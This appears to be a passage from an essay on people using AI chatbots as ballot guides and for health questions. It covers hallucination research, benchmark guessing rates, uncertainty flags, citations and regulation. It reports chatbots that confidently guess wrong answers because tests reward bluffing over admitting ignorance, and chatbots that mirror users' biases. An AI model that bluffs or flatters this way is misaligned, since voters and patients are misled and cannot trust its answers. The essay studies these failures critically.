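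Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian. It avoided answering until he told it to use the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure everything was correct. Robert Siebelink, a Californian with 61 candidates for governor to consider, filled out his ballot with Claude in less than half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. His confidence shows that he found the task manageable, but it doesn't establish that his facts were right.

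Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor and a senior author of both persuasion papers, uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum to an AI and asked who best matched his values. The video gave the AI a direct record of what the candidates had said. Rand then described his choices to friends who followed local politics, which gave him an independent check, and they agreed with his reasoning.

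Rand nevertheless warned that the quality of the output is limited by the quality of the input, because AI tends to mirror users' biases and present candidates from the voter's own point of view. If a voter asks which candidate is toughest on crime, for instance, the answer will probably rank the candidates on toughness and may not mention their other differences. Rand's warning is consistent with the one-sided questions that Sharma, Liao and Xiao recorded. A voter who thinks to ask for the best case for each candidate can get a fuller picture.

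### Early research on the 2026 midterms

The effect of chatbots on votes in November 2026 is unknown. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. They said they were still working out how to analyse their data and that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. But Berinsky thought it was already clear that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

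According to Fortune (2025), an earlier MIT project put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day before the 2024 election and collected more than 16 million answers. These answers can show how responses vary. Learning whether they changed any votes is slow work because researchers would also need to follow voters, ideally after randomly giving some of them access to a chatbot.

### An affordable guide or an unaccountable adviser

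The main argument for using chatbots as ballot guides is that even an imperfect summary could be a large improvement for voters who would otherwise guess or leave most of the ballot blank. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told *The New York Times* that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office researching their choices. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, said he had spent about 20 hours on research before his previous election and one hour with Claude this time, including checking some of the links.

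Critics can answer that chatbots influence voters without being accountable in the way newspapers and parties are. When a newspaper endorses a candidate, every reader sees the same endorsement, and rivals can dispute it. A party's voter guide has an obvious purpose. A chatbot gives its advice in private and may give different advice to the next person. If it leaves out a candidate, as chatbots often do, that candidate may never find out. Velez also noted that chatbots probably favour candidates with more coverage in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have begun to publish material in formats they expect chatbots to pick up, such as bullet points.

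Companies can also change a chatbot without voters noticing. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had the same name and were thought to be about the same size, but they differed by 3.5 points in persuasion and about 12.5 points in accuracy. A voter who had learned how much to trust the older version would have trusted the newer, less accurate one too much.

The evidence for chatbots is stronger as sources of facts than as advisers on whom to vote for. In most of these experiments, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search, or more, and BallotBot did better than a conventional guide when it worked from an official text. No experiment has yet tested whether voters who ask an ordinary chatbot for recommendations choose candidates who share their views. Researchers could test this by asking voters for their positions on a set of issues, giving some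 of them a chatbot, and comparing each voter's positions with the record of the candidate they choose.

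## What calibrated trust would require of systems and users

People can match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy only if they can see which of its answers are doubtful. The chatbot therefore has to indicate when it has no reliable answer, mark uncertain claims, cite pages that support what it writes, and refer users to an official source for some questions. In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed when they had no reliable answer. Users still have to decide which answers to check, and they can do this by comparing the likely harm from an error with the effort of looking the answer up.

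### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Engineers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace them to two stages of training.

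In the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce patterns in a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An unusual local voting rule could be just as hard to learn.

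Developers then train the model further and use tests to judge the result. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a registration deadline, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who aim for the best score will therefore tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

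They propose that each question state how confident a model should be before it answers, and that wrong answers lose points accordingly:

Penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

The threshold t is the confidence a model needs before it should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, a guess about the deadline with a 30% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so the model would score better by answering "I don't know".

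Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the best-known tests. They think a separate hallucination test would do little as long as a model that admits ignorance scores worse on the tests developers compete over. Web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess when a search finds no clear answer.

Language models can decline questions they can't answer correctly, though some researchers think they can never stop hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. But a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, although nobody would use it. Larger models have some basis for deciding when to decline, because they can estimate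 fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right.

### How often leading models guessed in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, covers factual questions on health, law and other subjects. The firm calculates the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

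In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that share as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported it as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, and the Google models ran at high.

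The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the total. The table compares three of the models and shows how they would rank under different penalties. The shares of wrong answers, the 65% for Opus 5.5 and the last row follow from the firm's published scores.

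| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48% | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong answers | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | 42 | 44 | 13 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first if only right answers count and last if each error loses three points, although it might have declined more questions if the instructions had included that penalty. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus 5.5. Someone who uses both and trusts them equally will therefore trust at least one of them too much or too little.

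Chatbots can quickly come to guess less when a company works on the problem, but the improvement may not last. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis then updated the test, and on the new version GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, at 59% compared with 50%.

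These rates come from hard questions, since the update removed those that were too easy for models. They don't reliably predict how often a chatbot will invent a registration deadline when it can look one up. In late October, Google was still offering both Gemini models only to selected users, so few voters could have benefited from their caution before the midterms.

Artificial Analysis has partly made the change that Kalai and colleagues asked for. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of a model's score on its main index, and not guessing makes up another 5%. With these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and declines to answer the rest, one more guess would raise its score on average only if the guess had more than a 56% chance of being right.

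### Doubt about particular claims

Chatbots can usually give a partial answer when they can't give a complete one. A reply about ibuprofen might be right about kidney risk but wrong about the maximum dose, and a general reminder that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help the reader identify the dose as the error.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested whether people notice a single wrong figure. They asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a search tool that returned links, and others used one that answered in sentences written by GPT-3.5.

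On four routine choices, people were about equally accurate with either tool (92% right with links and 95% with GPT-3.5), but those using GPT-3.5 took about half as long. On the fifth choice, GPT-3.5 tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using links. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for such a large car. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

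In a second experiment, 120 people made three choices using a tool built on GPT-3, an earlier model. Only the third choice was likely to involve a wrong figure. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on any measurement to which GPT-3 gave a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, plus green on the other measurements. On the third choice, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

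The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query included the whole comparison, 5 of 24 in the two colour groups asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice, and 15 of 31 did on the third. In the plain group, 2 of 19 did both times.

This is a much better result than Villavicencio and colleagues got when they shaded uncertain words in medical answers, which made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. One likely reason is that Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted only the numbers the decision depended on. They also made the red highlighting informative by giving GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice. A second query therefore returned the right figure, whereas an ordinary chatbot will often repeat its mistake. The experiment shows how much well-placed highlighting could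 help, but gives little evidence of how well a current chatbot would place it.

A chatbot can also express doubt by being less precise. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A voter who reads that registration closes "in early October, on a date that depends on your state" has learned something true and can see that she still needs to find her state's date.

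### Citations that support the claim

A reader who opens a cited page needs to find the claim there. States United cites a study that *The New York Times* commissioned in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, had sources that didn't support their claims. The searches were on general subjects, and the figures aren't rates of factual error, because an unsupported statement can still be true.

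Companies have little commercial reason to fix citations that don't support their claims, because few people open the links, and Li and Aral found that links raise trust even when one of them is bad. Before showing an answer, the software could compare each claim with the passage it cites, then remove or flag any claim the passage doesn't support. Linking to the exact sentence would also let users check a claim in seconds instead of minutes.

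The pages that support an answer must also be reliable. In its early 2026 test, States United counted 3,481 links in answers to voters' questions. Of these, 41.5% led to state and local government sites, 12.3% to Wikipedia, and 7.6% to Reddit, YouTube and similar sites. A YouTube link might lead to a secretary of state's channel or to someone spreading false election claims, and voters can't tell which from the answer. Labelling official sources would help them more than adding links.

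### Sending people to an official source

For some questions, a chatbot can take the crucial fact from an outside source instead of generating it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two examples. ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. Its answers also link to official election sources. After polls close in the United States and Brazil, ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press.

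OpenAI announced that the Democracy Works information was live on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, when registration had already closed in some states. The announcement contains no figures on whether answers became more accurate.

Google's plan to show official polling places and deadlines in Search and Gemini is similar. Claude's TurboVote banner is a weaker measure because it depends on the voter to click. AI answers can also name the right office without giving a usable link. States United found that Google's written summaries named a state election site in every answer about polling places, but only two-thirds of those answers linked directly to one. For other questions, the summaries named a site half the time and linked to one about a quarter of the time.

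The harder task is to recognise which questions need official data. "When is my registration deadline?" is easy to recognise, but a voter might ask whether her sister can drop off her ballot, unaware that her state has a rule about who can return one. ChatGPT Health's unreliable crisis banner was a similar failure of recognition.

Health questions have no equivalent of the election office. A drug database can give a general warning about ibuprofen, but the patient's own pharmacist or doctor is often the right person to say whether that warning applies to them.

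### When to check an answer

Users don't have to check everything. A check is worth making if:

Chance that the answer is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would waste 60 minutes of someone's time, perhaps on an unnecessary trip, and checking takes 2 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2/60, or 3.3%. In the October test of voting answers, 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. At that rate, an unchecked answer wastes an average of 3.5 minutes, so it makes sense to spend 2 minutes checking.

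The error rate at which an answer is worth checking falls as the stakes rise. A voter who would give up ten hours rather than lose her vote should check any answer her vote depends on if it has more than a 0.33% chance of being wrong. Few chatbots are that reliable about deadlines. For a possible heart attack, the potential loss is so great that no realistic error rate justifies relying on a chatbot's reassurance, and spending time on more searches adds to the danger.

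The rule assumes that a check always finds the error in time. If it finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 6.7%. Some checks are also expensive. A patient who would lose half a day's pay to see a doctor about a mild rash may reasonably act on a fairly good answer, or call a pharmacist first.

The same figures show how confident a chatbot should be before it states a deadline plainly. If it doesn't give a date, the voter spends 2 minutes looking it up. If it gives one and she doesn't check, she loses 60 minutes if the date is wrong. It should give a plain answer only if it is more than 96.7% confident, which corresponds to a penalty of 29 points for each error in the scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A test that deducts only one point is far too lenient for questions like this.

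A chatbot that flags doubtful answers can save users a lot of checking. In another invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. It flags 200 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. Only the flagged answers are worth checking, because 20% of them are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the rest.

| What users do | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
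|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Check everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Check only flagged answers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Flags let users check only a fifth of the answers and halve the combined burden of checking and missed errors. Without flags, the best policy is to check every answer, which few people will do.

### What users can learn

People can learn how reliable a particular chatbot is if they find out when it was wrong, as Jones and colleagues showed with their argumentative assistant. Ordinary use provides little of this feedback and may lead people to trust a chatbot too much. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, participants began with a short tutorial on how to use their tool and what to expect from it. They then usually got four good answers in a row before the bad one, which gave them good reason to stop looking for mistakes. The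 tutorial clearly wasn't enough, but the experiment had no group without it, so it doesn't show whether the tutorial helped.

Companies could supply some of the missing feedback by publishing how often their chatbots are right about registration deadlines, drug interactions and other common subjects. A user can apply the checking rule much better if she has a figure for her kind of question than if she has only a warning that AI can make mistakes. General warnings can lower trust, but they don't help her decide which answers to doubt.

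Another skill is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Aslett and colleagues found that people who copied a false article's headline or address into Google were much more likely to get unreliable sites, so it would help to teach users to search for the subject ("Arizona ballot signature deadline 2026") without the chatbot's claim about it. Teaching them to go straight to the state's election site would be even simpler.

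### Better judges or better answers

One view is that users should learn to judge answers, because no chatbot will be right every time. Users also know things the provider doesn't, such as which blood-pressure drug they take, and the habit of questioning a chatbot may help them judge what they read on websites or hear from relatives. The opposing view is that providers should make answers reliable enough that people rarely need to judge them, just as patients aren't expected to test their own ibuprofen for purity.

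The evidence on how well people judge the content of answers favours the second view. In both the experiments on single answers and the Oxford trial, people were poor at telling a chatbot's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Judging medical content takes medical knowledge, which the user lacked when she asked. Better answers also reach everyone who uses the product, including people who read an AI summary they didn't ask for.

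The invented example allows a rough comparison of what each approach could achieve. If the provider cut errors from 50 to 20 in 1,000 answers and added no flags, users could stop checking and would lose 1,200 minutes, slightly more than with flags and the original 50 errors. If the provider did both, and flags still caught four-fifths of the errors, the total would fall to 640 minutes. Unlike flags, which help only people who act on them, a lower error rate also helps those who never check.

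A reasonable objection to relying on providers is that people become careless with a system that is nearly always right, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. When an error would cause only a small loss, someone who stops checking answers that are wrong 1% of the time may be making a sensible choice. Carelessness is a serious problem when an error could affect an emergency or cause a missed deadline, because even a 1% error rate is too high in those cases.

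Users would then need only to give the chatbot the relevant details, recognise decisions that are too important to leave to it, and know where to take those decisions. It takes a few minutes to learn to confirm voting deadlines with an election office, but much longer to learn enough medicine to notice that a chatbot has misread a symptom.

### The commercial cost of honest doubt

Companies may resist all this because admitting doubt could drive users away. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions of doubt made people less willing to use the system. A cautious model can also be frustrating. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, declined or only partly answered about half the questions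 in the Artificial Analysis test.

Expressing doubt about specific information may only slightly lower people's ratings of a tool. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who saw coloured highlighting rated the tool's reliability at 3.8 (red only) or 4.0 (both colours) on a 5-point scale, compared with 4.1 for plain text. They rated their experience at 3.9 or 3.7, compared with 4.2. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all four ratings were lower with highlighting, and with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. About twice as many people made the right decision on the hard choice when they saw highlighting.

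A model that rarely guesses can also be competitive. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in late October with one of the lowest guessing rates, though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken it by mid-November. Google still faced a trade-off, since Carbon's share of correct answers was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but Carbon also guessed more often.

The objection is more convincing as a prediction of what companies will do than as a defence of confident answers. Users notice when a chatbot admits doubt but often never learn that a confident answer was wrong, so a company can lose customers for being honest and keep them despite its mistakes. One hesitant chatbot among several confident ones will also look like the worst. Widely used tests that penalise guessing would reduce this disadvantage by showing buyers the confident chatbots' errors.

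Laws can also hold competitors to the same rules. California's AB 489 limits how AI systems may imply that they hold a medical licence. Implying this can raise trust without improving the answer, as the "Doctor" label did in one experiment. A ban on false credentials is also fairly easy to enforce, because an official can check the chatbot's text for claims of a licence. Regulating a fluent, doctor-like style would be much harder.

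California is adding to these rules quickly. By mid-September 2026, the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* reports more than twenty new AI laws by early October, three of them with significant effects on health care. Limits on misleading cues can reduce unwarranted trust, but they don't give patients a way to recognise a good answer. A duty to publish error rates by subject, or to show that each citation supports its claim, would do more to help patients judge answers.
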